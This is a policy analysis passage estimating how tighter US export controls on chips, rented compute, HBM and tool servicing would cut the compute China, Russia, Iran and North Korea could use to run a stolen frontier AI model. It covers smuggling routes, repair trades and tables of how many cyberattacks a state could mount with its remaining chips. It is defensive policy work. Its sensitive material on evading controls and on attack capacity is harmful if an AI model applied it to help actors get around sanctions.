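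Many engineers outside Nvidia can evidently fix its chips, a question ChinaTalk left open. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, found around a dozen Chinese companies repairing Nvidia AI chips, mostly H100s and A100s. One could repair up to 500 a month and another up to 200. If the dozen averaged 200 a month, they could fix about 29,000 a year, enough for a fleet of 320,000 chips if 9 per cent failed each year.

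Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU in China generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. That implies 20 to 50 per cent need repair each year, far more than Meta's data suggest, perhaps because some of the GPUs had run around the clock for years. If repair shops could fix three-quarters of the failed GPUs, the permanent loss would be 5 to 13 per cent a year. One shop charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, 1 or 2 per cent of what a smuggled H200 cost in October 2026.

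This repair trade also suggests what could happen if service on chipmaking tools ended. Nvidia cannot legally repair restricted chips in China or supply replacements, and local businesses have taken over the work. But a lithography machine is much harder to repair than a circuit board.

A state also needs spare chips to keep a service running. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error records from the Delta supercomputer to project that large systems need 5 to 20 per cent spare capacity. The million agents would therefore need 210,000 to 240,000 H100e rather than 200,000.

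Failures disrupt training more than inference. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44 per cent of the time for training. Their method, which restarts only the affected group of chips, raises this to 80 per cent. When a server fails during inference, only the copy of the model running on it stops.

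### From promise to rule

BIS can restrict a particular product within days by writing to its manufacturer. In late August 2022, six weeks before the first general rule, it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling A100s and H100s to China without a licence.

General rules take longer, and mistakes in them can take a year to correct. BIS took a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of these chips in that time, equivalent to 155,000 H100s.

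The longest delay was in controlling rented compute. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. The government promised a replacement, but it did not appear until November 2026. During those 18 months, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

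Politics probably causes more of this delay than drafting the rules does. The Treasury Secretary said four government agencies wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, AsiaOne reports, but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. The November rule came days after Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal involving Megaspeed (he has since returned). The theft of a leading model might end such disagreements just as quickly.

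BIS filed the finished rule on 16 November, according to Morrison Foerster, and put it into force just three days later.

### Buying ahead of a rule

Buyers who expect a restriction bring their purchases forward, which can cancel its effect for months. Suppose Chinese companies know six months ahead that a rule will halve their supply of 1 million H100e a year, and they buy 50 per cent more than usual until it takes effect. They gain an extra 250,000 H100e. The rule removes 500,000 a year, so offsetting those purchases takes six months. Two years after the rule takes effect, China's compute is 16 per cent lower than it would have been without the rule, instead of 21 per cent lower had companies not bought early.

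High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the clearest case of stockpiling delaying a control's effect. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* that Chinese companies had been buying more HBM since early that year. China accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024. US officials planned to announce the restrictions in August but did not do so until December, and they then gave companies a month to comply, which let Samsung ship another 7 million stacks. Epoch AI estimates that the resulting stockpile protected Huawei for well over a year.

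The rush to buy chips before the October 2023 rule achieved much less. In August 2023 the trade publication DatacenterDynamics reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Of that, $1 billion was for delivery in 2023, including about 100,000 A800s, and $4 billion was for 2024. Because the rule came before the 2024 deliveries, at most a fifth of the order by value could arrive without a licence.

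The difference was how much the seller could supply. Patel and colleagues explain that Samsung had HBM available because it had won little business from the makers of leading Western accelerators. Nvidia had more orders than it could fill and still does, so news of another restriction on its chips would probably cause only a small rush.

Chipmaking tools are easier to stockpile because American and allied controls rarely start together. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often match a new US rule six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies can order several years' worth of equipment, and Japanese suppliers charge extra for fast delivery.

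Rented compute can't be stockpiled the way chips can, since unused hours don't carry over. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* warned customers shortly before the November rule, but they could only sign contracts and use the chips more heavily while they still had access. Operators could still import more chips before the rule took effect and keep them afterwards.

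### Delay by measure

The table shows roughly how long each measure would take if officials started now. Most of the figures are based on past cases, but the estimates of how long it would take for working compute to change are partly judgement.

| Measure | Writing the rule | Compliance | Until working compute changes | Past case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Weeks under the existing rule, up to 18 months for a new one | Days for new chips, 90 days for existing services | Immediate once access ends | Remote-access rule, 2025–2026 |
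| Chip sales | Days by letter, up to a year for a general rule | Days | 1–3 months, then gradual | A800 and H800, 2022–2023 |
| Smuggling | Months for a new law | Up to a year for location checks | 1–3 months, then gradual | Supermicro charges, about 10 months after the shipments |
| HBM | 4–9 months | About a month | 1–2 years with a large stockpile, a few months without | December 2024 rule |
| Servicing of tools | Months | Days for US firms, 5–10 months for allies | 3–6 months for a new line, a year or more for an established one | Fujian Jinhua in 2018, YMTC in 2022 |
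| New tools | Months | 5–10 months for allies | 1–3 years | Dutch limits in late 2023, a year after the first US rule |

Tighter controls on chip sales and smuggling would take one to three months to affect China's working compute, which would keep growing at its old rate while chips already delivered were being installed.

Memory controls should now work faster than they did in 2024 because the Samsung stockpile is almost gone. If a crackdown stopped smuggled HBM next spring, Huawei might finish fewer accelerators by the summer. The amount smuggled is small, though, and Chinese companies could build up a new stockpile if they learned of the crackdown early.

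The stages can overlap. Officials could draft a rule before any theft, which would remove most of the first delay. They could also make it take effect immediately, although companies with goods in transit would bear the cost.

### Before the weights lose their lead

The time a measure takes to work counts from when officials discover the theft, but the stolen weights keep their lead only until other developers catch up. If the model is six months ahead when it is stolen and officials discover the theft a month later, a measure has five months to take effect before the lead is gone.

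Rented compute is the only large source of compute that officials could cut off in that time. Until 17 February 2027, data centres that already serve Chinese companies may continue without a licence. After that date, BIS could revoke the licences it has granted, and operators that obeyed would have to end access within days or weeks. If this took a month, China would lose that compute for the last four months of the model's lead. Officials might not be able to cut off customers who had hidden their identity.

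Tighter limits on chip sales and smuggling could begin in time but would achieve little. Even if they halved all new supply within a month, working compute would be only about 5 per cent lower when the lead ended, and the reduction would be smaller if many chips were waiting for installation. A crackdown on smuggled HBM might affect a few thousand accelerators near the end of the lead. Restrictions on servicing might delay new production lines, but those lines would not have produced many finished chips within five months. A ban on new tools would have no effect in that time.

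These slower measures matter for later thefts. The HBM rule of December 2024 did not stop Huawei from increasing its output in 2025, but by October 2026 Chinese companies were short of memory. A state that stole a model that autumn would have faced a shortage that BIS had helped to create almost two years earlier. A ban on lithography machines from the end of 2027 would affect the compute available for a model stolen in about 2030.

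## Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia probably has 10,000 to 40,000 H100e, Iran a few thousand at most and North Korea perhaps a few hundred. These figures are guesses from scattered evidence, because no reliable count exists. All three stocks are tiny next to China's, but about 1,000 H100s could run thousands of copies of a stolen model. New sales bans would deny these states almost no additional compute, because existing bans cover nearly everything. Better enforcement could deny them more, though probably not enough to stop them from using stolen models to hack.

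### The embargoes in force

Russia, Iran and North Korea are all in Country Group D:5, a group of more than 20 countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The US controls on chip sales and rented compute therefore apply to them as they do to China.

Each state also faces a wider embargo. The United States has banned almost all trade with Iran since 1995. UN Security Council Resolution 2397 (2017) forbids every country, including China and Russia, to sell North Korea machinery or electrical equipment, which includes computers. An earlier resolution prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with the country, as 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) explains.

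Since February 2022 the United States and its allies have required licences for nearly all chips and computers going to Russia, and have refused nearly all applications. China, Turkey, India and the United Arab Emirates have not adopted these controls. Nvidia chips reach Russia through those four countries at a premium, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions, China is building its own*.

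### Russia

Russia's best-documented accelerators are in supercomputers that the state-owned bank Sberbank (Sber) and the internet company Yandex built before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Yandex announced three machines in 2021 with a total of 3,776 A100s, and Sber's Christofari Neo has about 800. At 0.32 H100e each, these chips come to about 1,500 H100e.

Sanctions have not completely halted Russia's imports of the American chips it needs for training, although AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that they have. The Russian cloud company Selectel lists H100s and H200s among the chips it rents out, and the server maker YADRO has tested a machine with up to four H200s, according to www1.ru (2026). HSE University in Moscow plans to open a cluster by the end of 2026 that can perform 360,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second. Only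 recent chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwells, handle 4-bit arithmetic directly. But at about 9,000 trillion operations a second for each B200, the cluster would need only 40 B200s, or 100 H100e.

The largest known shipments went through India. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers worth $300 million in five months. This server model holds eight high-end Nvidia or AMD accelerators, so the shipments could have contained about 8,900 chips, with roughly six times the compute of the pre-war machines. The servers averaged $270,000 each, and eight H100s alone would have cost about $200,000 at normal prices, so the premium at the border was modest, though the final buyers may have paid more.

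The Finnish broadcaster Yle found from customs records that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million of Nvidia products since the invasion (RBC-Ukraine, *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*). That is about a third of the value of the Dell servers, probably because customs records list a complete server under its maker's name. The total also includes Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and other devices. Investigators have found some of these modules in the wreckage of Russian weapons (Morales, 2026, *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*). Dividing the €100 million by the price of an H100 would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of how many AI chips Russia bought.

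Spending is a better guide to recent imports. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the Russian research firm TAdviser that Russia's market for AI accelerators was worth 62.7 billion rubles, or about $800 million, in 2025. Buyers spent much of that on weak chips, and the most popular model was the RTX 4060, a gaming card. If a tenth to three-quarters of the money went on data-centre chips, at an assumed $40,000 per H100e, Russia gained 2,000 to 15,000 H100e that year. Adding two years of imports at that rate to the pre-war machines and half to all of the Indian shipments gives the range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100e.

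In October 2026 Ukrainian drones took some of this compute offline when they hit Sber and Yandex data centres that held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services soon returned, but full repairs could take up to six months, about as long as stolen weights usually keep their lead. Russian companies keep details of their data centres confidential, so the number of accelerators lost is unclear.

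After Ukrainian drone strikes, President Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure running, according to *Ordinul dat de Putin după ce dronele ucrainene au început să lovească* (Stan, 2026). If the government used the same authority to claim a tenth of Russia's accelerators, it would have 1,000 to 4,000 H100e for a stolen model without buying any chips.

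Russia makes no advanced chips that could replace the imports. The Russian company Tramplin Electronics sells a processor called Irtysh, but it is a general-purpose processor based on a Chinese design, and such processors are a poor substitute for accelerators.

Russia's loss of skilled staff matters less for running a stolen model than for building a competitive AI industry, which takes far more people. An industry group estimated that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had left within a month of the invasion of Ukraine, according to Fortune (2022), and Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames emigration, sanctions and weak property rights for the country's lag in AI. Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek together accounted for more than a third of the tokens on Yandex's AI platform in the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged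 in Russia* (2026). The engineers who serve those models to paying customers could probably serve a stolen one.

### Iran

Iran's largest documented machines are much smaller. The Simorgh supercomputer, which opened in 2021 with some imported hardware, was rated at one petaflop, according to HPCwire (2021). If that rating used 64-bit numbers, as supercomputer ratings usually do, about 15 H100s could match it.

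In August 2025 Iran's vice-president for science, Hossein Afshin, said that the equipment for a national GPU farm was ready and would start operating in October, according to ANA's *VP* (2025). He did not say how many chips the farm would have. It is unclear whether it opened on time or survived the American and Israeli strikes of 2026.

Iran's AI budget puts a rough ceiling on the number of chips it could have bought. Iran wants to be among the world's ten leading AI powers by 2032, and officials spoke of investing $20 billion, but the government has earmarked only $115 million, according to The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* (2025). Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for smuggled chips. At that markup, an H100 would cost $75,000, and the whole $115 million would buy about 1,500. The armed forces may have bought others from their own budgets, so a few thousand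 at most is a safer guess.

Iran cannot make accelerators itself, and most of its foreign components have come through the Emirates. CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution* predicts that this route will shrink and that suppliers will shift to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct sales from China. US prosecutors' procurement cases usually concern weapons parts. In December 2024, for example, they charged two men over American drone navigation technology. Such cases show that Iran's networks can move small, valuable electronics, but not how many AI chips have reached Iran.

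The National also reports power cuts and an exodus of young AI specialists. It quotes the analyst Mohammed Soliman, who argues that Iran lacks the stable electricity that large data centres need. Unreliable power is a serious obstacle to a national AI industry but a minor one to running a stolen model, since 1,000 H100s need only about 1.4 megawatts, which a few diesel generators could supply.

### North Korea

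The public evidence on North Korea's hardware is even thinner. A South Korean institute reported in November 2025 that North Korean researchers had used Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700" cards for work on facial recognition and voice synthesis, according to Particle.news' *South Korean Report*. Nvidia never sold a card with that name, so the report probably means the RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018. Matching one H100's arithmetic speed would take about 16 of these cards, and just storing a model of 2 trillion parameters would take 250. A defector quoted in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* names access to high-performance hardware as one of the main obstacles to the country's AI work.

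North Korea's hackers may have better machines than its academics who publish. The South Korean security firm Genians reported in August 2026 that the hacking group Kimsuky had run language models on its own servers. *THE OFFLINE TURN*, by cyberwarrior76, calls the evidence credible but uncorroborated. Small models run on ordinary hardware, so the finding, even if confirmed, would be weak evidence of how many accelerators North Korea has.

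North Korea's main strength is its staff abroad. Thousands of its IT workers hold remote jobs under false identities, and some specifically seek work at AI companies. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who used a language model to answer questions in an interview with an AI-focused organisation, and who heard the same day from about 20 other companies with AI jobs. Some of these workers are authorised to steal their employers' intellectual property. A worker inside an AI developer could help steal the weights and might also use the employer's cloud account to run them, which chip export controls would not prevent.

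Money is not the main constraint either. A thousand H200s would cost about $115 million at the prices sellers in China were asking in October 2026. The FBI says North Korea stole about 13 times that much, roughly $1.5 billion, from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

### What 1,000 H100s could do with stolen weights

Suppose one of these states has 1,000 H100s in 125 servers and has stolen the hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters. At 5 per cent utilisation, the chips could run about 5,000 agents at once. Running around the clock, those agents would work as many hours as 21,000 people on 40-hour weeks.

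Each attack on the AISI's hardest simulated network takes about 84 chip-hours, so a state with 1,000 chips could carry out 286 such attacks a day. If real targets took a hundred times as much compute, it could still finish nearly three a day, or about 1,000 a year.

The table shows what happens as the state loses chips:

| H100s left | Agents at once | Attacks a day at the AISI's level | Attacks on targets a hundred times harder |
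|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 286 | 3 a day |
| 500 | 2,500 | 143 | 10 a week |
| 100 | 500 | 29 | 2 a week |
| 32 | 50 | 3 | 1 every five weeks |

The state loses capacity in proportion to its hardware until it is down to about 100 chips. Below that, the loss is faster, because the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes however few agents use them. A group of 32 H100s has 2,560 gigabytes of memory, which leaves room for only 56 agents with records of 10 gigabytes each. Those agents run slightly slower than the 50 tokens a second assumed in the table. With fewer than 25 chips, the full model no longer fits, though a version compressed to four bits would.

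The state could also fine-tune the model, but it lacks the compute to train a successor. The hypothetical final run of 40 trillion tokens would take five years, not counting experiments.

### Pressure on intermediaries

Yle's customs data shows that more than 300 companies supplied Nvidia products to Russia, most of them only once. The US or EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of them, according to *российские компании приобрели компоненты Nvidia на сумму свыше €100 млн* (UNN, 2026). Sanctioning a company after its only delivery does not recover the products, and its owners can register another company.

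Pressure on suppliers further up the chain may work better. RBC-Ukraine cites an investigation by the YouTube channel Gamers Nexus, which found that shell companies had been sending H100s and H200s to Russia through China. When the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive broke in November 2026, the Chinese intermediaries ran short of chips and tried to order from an American IT company, which refused for fear of prosecution. One refusal is weak evidence, but it suggests that honest sellers become more careful when they expect an investigation.

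The EU already requires exporters of sensitive goods to bar their customers from reselling the goods to Russia, and CSIS proposes extending this "no re-export" clause to Iran. The clause gives a manufacturer grounds to cut off a distributor that breaks it, but a shell company would sign it anyway. Location checks under the Chip Security Act would help more because they do not depend on the buyer's promise.

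Governments can also target payments. In June 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Nobitex, which handled more than half of the digital assets flowing into Iran in 2025, according to Willkie's *OFAC designates Iran’s largest digital asset exchanges* (2026). Russia's experience suggests the effect will be limited. Steptoe (2026) reports that its exchange Grinex kept operating after the United States, Britain and the EU sanctioned it.

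If all these steps together stopped 20 to 60 per cent of the chips, the range assumed for smuggling into China, they would deny roughly the following:

| State | H100e arriving each year | H100e denied each year |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2,000–15,000 | 400–9,000 |
| Iran | 200–1,500 | 40–900 |
| North Korea | 0–200 | 0–120 |

The Russian row rests on the spending estimate. The Iranian and North Korean figures are little more than guesses.

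### Rented compute

The November rule's limit of about 760 H100s is high for a small state. A Russian company that rented the full allowance from a foreign data centre could get about three-quarters as much compute as the state could get from 1,000 H100s of its own.

Kazakhstan is the most likely place for Russian companies to rent compute. In November 2026 its president told Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome there, and a recent Russian decree lets companies use data centres abroad if the security services agree. The Kazakh bank Freedom Holding says it is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which would provide about 6,000 H100e. AsiaOne reports no plan by the bank to serve Russian customers, and the bank's founder has cut his business ties with Russia. But Kazakhstan is not among the five countries where the November rule requires a licence for nearly every shipment.

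BIS could set a much lower limit for companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea, or bar them entirely. This would do little harm to data centres, since few depend on these companies' business. Washington also has some influence over Kazakhstan, the only country to have joined both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reports that American officials have signalled that Kazakhstan may not be able to stay in both.

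A lower limit would restrict North Korea less, because it would never rent under its own name. The researcher Hyuk Kim has urged cloud companies to vet customers more strictly for this reason, according to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*. But North Korean workers who can pass a video interview under a false identity can probably open a cloud account too.

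### Chinese chips and cloud services

China is the only supplier that could meet these states' needs without US consent. Reuters (2026) reports that Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips. AsiaOne reports that his talks in China were inconclusive. Epoch AI (2026) assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to Chinese customers because it has seen no evidence of significant sales abroad.

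The usual explanation is scarcity. ByteDance alone has ordered $5.6 billion of Ascend 950PRs, and Tom's Hardware doubts that Huawei has many to spare for Sber. The shortage would matter if Russia wanted to build a large AI industry. But 1,000 H100e is about 2,000 950PRs, less than 0.3 per cent of the 750,000 Huawei planned to make in 2026, and Beijing could spare that many whenever it chose. Tighter controls on China's memory and chipmaking tools would not change this, because even a much smaller Chinese industry could supply 2,000 chips.

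Washington can only make it riskier to help these states. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break US rules, but Sber and Huawei are already under American restrictions and have little more to fear. Chinese banks and cloud companies with business in the West have more to lose, so the threat of sanctions might deter them from selling compute to Russia or Iran. A state that had stolen weights would also have reason to avoid Chinese data centres, because the host could copy the weights.

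### Do these states have anything left to lose?

Embargoed states already cannot legally buy the chips, so a new sales ban would take no legal supply from them. Better enforcement could still deny Russia some chips, because it seems to gain thousands of H100e a year in spite of the embargo, and those chips are part of its C₀. Some argue that tighter controls cannot deny embargoed states any more compute. That argument fits North Korea best, where there is little sign of any large supply to cut off.

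The opposite argument is that a small stock makes these states more vulnerable than China to losing chips. If China lost 300 H100s, it could replace them with chips used for video recommendations, with no noticeable effect. A state that used all of its 1,000 chips to run a stolen model would lose 1,500 agents from the same loss. Slow growth also makes a loss last longer. Losing 20 per cent of its stock sets a state back about four months if the stock doubles every year, but ten months if it grows by 30 per cent a year.

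However, a small state needs very few chips to recover. All 1,000 H100s would fit in 125 servers, about a ninth of what one Indian company reportedly sent to Russia in five months. Stopping 60 per cent of shipments to China would deny China about 60 per cent of the smuggled chips, but a state that needs only one shipment can keep trying. If each attempt had a 60 per cent chance of being caught, at least one of three would succeed 78 per cent of the time.

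Which argument is right depends mostly on what the state wants to do. Tighter enforcement could seriously limit a workforce of thousands of AI agents in Iran or North Korea. It would be much less effective against hacking, because a state cut from 1,000 chips to 100 could still attack two well-defended targets a week.

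## Adding up the extra cost

If the United States adopted every remaining measure at the start of 2027 and its allies followed, China would probably end that year with about 300,000 H100e (7 per cent) less than under existing controls. By the end of 2029 the gap might reach 800,000 H100e (10 per cent). Neither reduction would stop China from running a stolen model on a large scale.

### The baseline and the assumptions

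In the calculation below, a dagger (†) marks a judgement. Figures without one come from published estimates or follow from them by arithmetic.

The baseline, C₀, starts with about 3 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026, plus 350,000† that Chinese companies can still rent abroad after the November rule's 90 days run out. Chinese factories add 700,000† in 2027, 1 million in 2028 and 2 million† in 2029. The 2028 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei using Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the 2029 figure doubles it. Each year, smuggled chips add 350,000†, Nvidia's workstation cards add 90,000, and Chinese accelerators with smuggled HBM add 80,000. If 4 per cent of the chips in China fail each year, C₀ is 3.6 million H100e after three months, 4.4 million after twelve and 8.0 million after thirty-six.

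The next table gives the inputs for each measure. Where a cell has three values, they are for the low, central and high cases.

| Measure | H100e it targets | Share denied after evasion | Share Chinese chips replace | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | 155,000 / 350,000 / 555,000 in use† | 50%† | 10 / 5 / 0% at 12 months, 30 / 20 / 10% at 36† | March 2027 |
| Workstation cards | 20,000 / 90,000 / 180,000 a year | 90%† | Same | March 2027 |
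| Smuggled chips | 200,000 / 350,000 / 500,000 a year† | 20 / 40 / 60%, half as much in 2027† | Same | March 2027 |
| Smuggled HBM | 40,000 / 80,000 / 115,000 a year | 20 / 40 / 60%† | All / half / none† | Early 2028 |
| Servicing of tools | Chinese output | 0 / 5 / 20%† | Already included | 2028 |
| New lithography machines | Chinese output | 0 / 2 / 6%† | Already included | 2029 |

The table leaves out licensed sales of H200s and Blackwells, because Nvidia is not shipping either to China. It also assumes that rented compute, smuggling and card sales would otherwise stay at the same level for three years†.

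### What the whole package removes

In the first three months, BIS could restrict only the rented compute that operators supply under licences, under the recommender exemption or below the size limit. It would need investigations to find hidden customers and a new law to cut off access to data centres in the United States. New chips also take time to install, so by the end of March the state's installed compute would be smaller by only about a month's worth of lost cards and smuggled chips†.

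The results are in thousands of H100e, again for the low, central and high cases:

| | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | 43 / 85 / 128 | 78 / 175 / 278 | 78 / 175 / 278 |
| Workstation cards | 2 / 7 / 14 | 15 / 68 / 135 | 51 / 230 / 459 |
| Smuggled chips | 2 / 6 / 12 | 20 / 70 / 150 | 100 / 350 / 750 |
| Replaced by Chinese chips | 0 | −11 / −16 / 0 | −69 / −151 / −149 |
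| Lost Chinese production | 0 | 0 | 0 / 190 / 700 |
| **Extra denial, rounded** | **50 / 100 / 150** | **100 / 300 / 560** | **160 / 790 / 2,040** |
| Share of C₀ | 1 / 3 / 4% | 2 / 7 / 13% | 2 / 10 / 25% |

China's compute keeps growing in every case. Even in the high case, it would have 6 million H100e at the end of 2029, nearly twice what it starts with. By then, the package would put China about four months behind its baseline path in the central case, 11 months in the high case and less than a month in the low case.

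The low and high cases are extreme because each assumes that every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the likely range would be about 180,000 to 440,000 H100e after one year and 470,000 to 1.4 million after three. But the errors are not fully independent. For example, the limits on servicing and on new machines both depend on the MATCH Act, so a weak version of the act would weaken both.

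The November rule probably removed more compute than all these measures together would remove in their first year. The earlier estimate was 445,000 to 845,000 H100e. SemiAnalysis has since tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that operators delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the price Tencent agreed for its chips in Japan, that sum would pay for about 390,000 H100e. The comparison is rough because contracts differ in length and some of the delayed business may return, but it suggests the rule's effect was near the lower end of the range.

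### Measures that remove the same chips

Processor and memory losses can't be added together, because whichever is scarcer limits output. In the central case for 2028, ending service deprives Huawei of enough processors for 50,000 H100e, and a crackdown on smuggled HBM deprives it of enough memory for about 30,000. If processors and memory were in balance beforehand†, output falls by 50,000. Adding the two losses would give 80,000 and count some missing accelerators twice. Over 2028 and 2029, lost production in the central case is 190,000 H100e, whereas adding the losses would give about 250,000. In the low case, the HBM crackdown reduces memory bandwidth but not H100e, because Huawei sells the same processors with slower memory.

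The double counting grows as more measures are added. Suppose Huawei has processors and memory for 1 million H100e in 2028, and controls somehow hold CXMT's HBM capacity at its end-2026 level, which removes memory for 500,000. A crackdown on smuggling removes memory for another 70,000, and a strict end to servicing removes processors for 200,000. These figures add up to 770,000, but the actual loss is 570,000. Huawei would have processors for 800,000 H100e but memory for only 430,000, so ending servicing would not reduce its output any further.

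Some measures also make others more effective. Chinese factories can replace fewer smuggled chips if they are short of working tools, so the high case has the lowest replacement share.

### The inputs that matter most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their central values, gives these totals in thousands of H100e:

| Input changed | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 790 |
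| Licensed H200 sales would otherwise have resumed, with no limit from Beijing | 540–1,060 | 1,000–1,430 |
| Production lost through servicing and tool controls, from lowest to highest | 300 | 600–1,300 |
| Smuggled chips stopped, from lowest to highest | 250–370 | 590–1,110 |
| Rented compute removed, from lowest to highest | 200–390 | 720–880 |

Whether H200 sales to China would resume matters more than any estimate of evasion in the first year. That depends on decisions by the US and Chinese governments and Nvidia, so counting chips can't settle it. The US would be unlikely to let sales resume after a theft, so a formal ban adopted then would deny little extra compute. A ban adopted before any theft could deny a lot if the US government would otherwise have allowed sales to resume.

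By the third year, the effect on Chinese production matters about as much as smuggling. The estimate of that effect is also harder to improve with better data, because no large chip factory has yet had to run without ASML's service. How fast Chinese production will grow is uncertain too. If output were on course for Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, it might reach 4 million H100e in 2029 instead of 2 million, and the same percentage cut would remove twice as many chips that year.

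### What China could still do with a stolen model

The package prevents none of the four uses of stolen weights in any of the three cases.

| Use | H100e needed | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few operations | Tens | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Fine-tuning | Hundreds to a few thousand | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| Mass deployment | 200,000 for a million agents | Untouched | Slowed by up to 10% | Slowed by 13% after a year and 25% after three |
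| Training a successor | Hundreds of thousands for months, plus experiments | Almost untouched | About 4 months behind by the end of 2029 | About 11 months behind by the end of 2029 |

Fine-tuning can be very cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House China committee, put the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars of compute. No plausible chip control could stop a state from getting that much compute.

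The percentages for mass deployment assume that the state's project loses the same share of its compute as the country as a whole†, but Beijing would more likely protect it. A fair guess, given earlier, is that Beijing could gather 100,000 to 300,000 H100e within weeks. The midpoint, 200,000, is 6 per cent of the compute China starts with. The same share of the high-case total in 2029 would be about 360,000 H100e, enough for 1.8 million agents.

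Training is more exposed because the best chips for it are the ones Chinese companies rent or smuggle. The Business Times reports that Z.AI (Zhipu) hoped to finish training a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters by the end of 2026, and that the November rule could push its release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A source also blamed part of the delay on American safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on a rival's answers. A state with stolen weights would still need the compute, though not those answers.

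### Does much denial remain, or little?

The best evidence that much smuggling remains is the 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that Nanos and colleagues trace to China. Their trade data suggest that smugglers would bring in 550,000 H100e in 2026. If that rate would otherwise hold each year and enforcement stopped 60 per cent of it, the three-year total would rise from 790,000 to about 1.2 million H100e. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The two largest inputs in the sensitivity table, the return of licensed sales and the loss of Chinese production, support his position most.

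The opposite view is strongest for inference. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Tao that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips can already handle many inference tasks. Experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) say more curbs would speed up domestic alternatives, and Huang warns that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market. Global Times is a state outlet and Huang has chips to sell, but the estimate can account for faster substitution. If Chinese chips replaced 60 per cent of the lost imports and rentals by the third year instead of 20 per cent, the extra compute denied would fall from 790,000 H100e to about 490,000.

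The two sides disagree about how much smuggling there is, whether sales would resume and how fast Chinese chips will make up the shortfall. They also focus on different uses of the chips. People who want to preserve an American lead care about training, where several hundred thousand good chips matter a great deal, while Chinese analysts mostly talk about serving models cheaply. Xiang Ligang, one of Tao's interviewees, accepts that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for quite some time. The sceptics are right about a state that has just stolen a model and wants to run it, because China would still have nearly 7 million H100e even under the 1.2 million estimate.

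### The package as a penalty

A government might also hope that the prospect of tighter controls would stop a state from stealing a model in the first place. For that, the state has to expect worse treatment if it steals than if it doesn't. Let p be the chance that Washington tightens controls after a theft, allowing for the possibility that nobody discovers it. Let q be the chance that Washington tightens them anyway, and D the compute that tightening would deny. Then

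expected penalty = (p − q) × D.

If D is 300,000 H100e, p is 80 per cent and q is 20 per cent (invented figures), the expected penalty is 180,000 H100e. If q rises to 70 per cent, the penalty falls to 30,000 H100e, even though the controls are no weaker.

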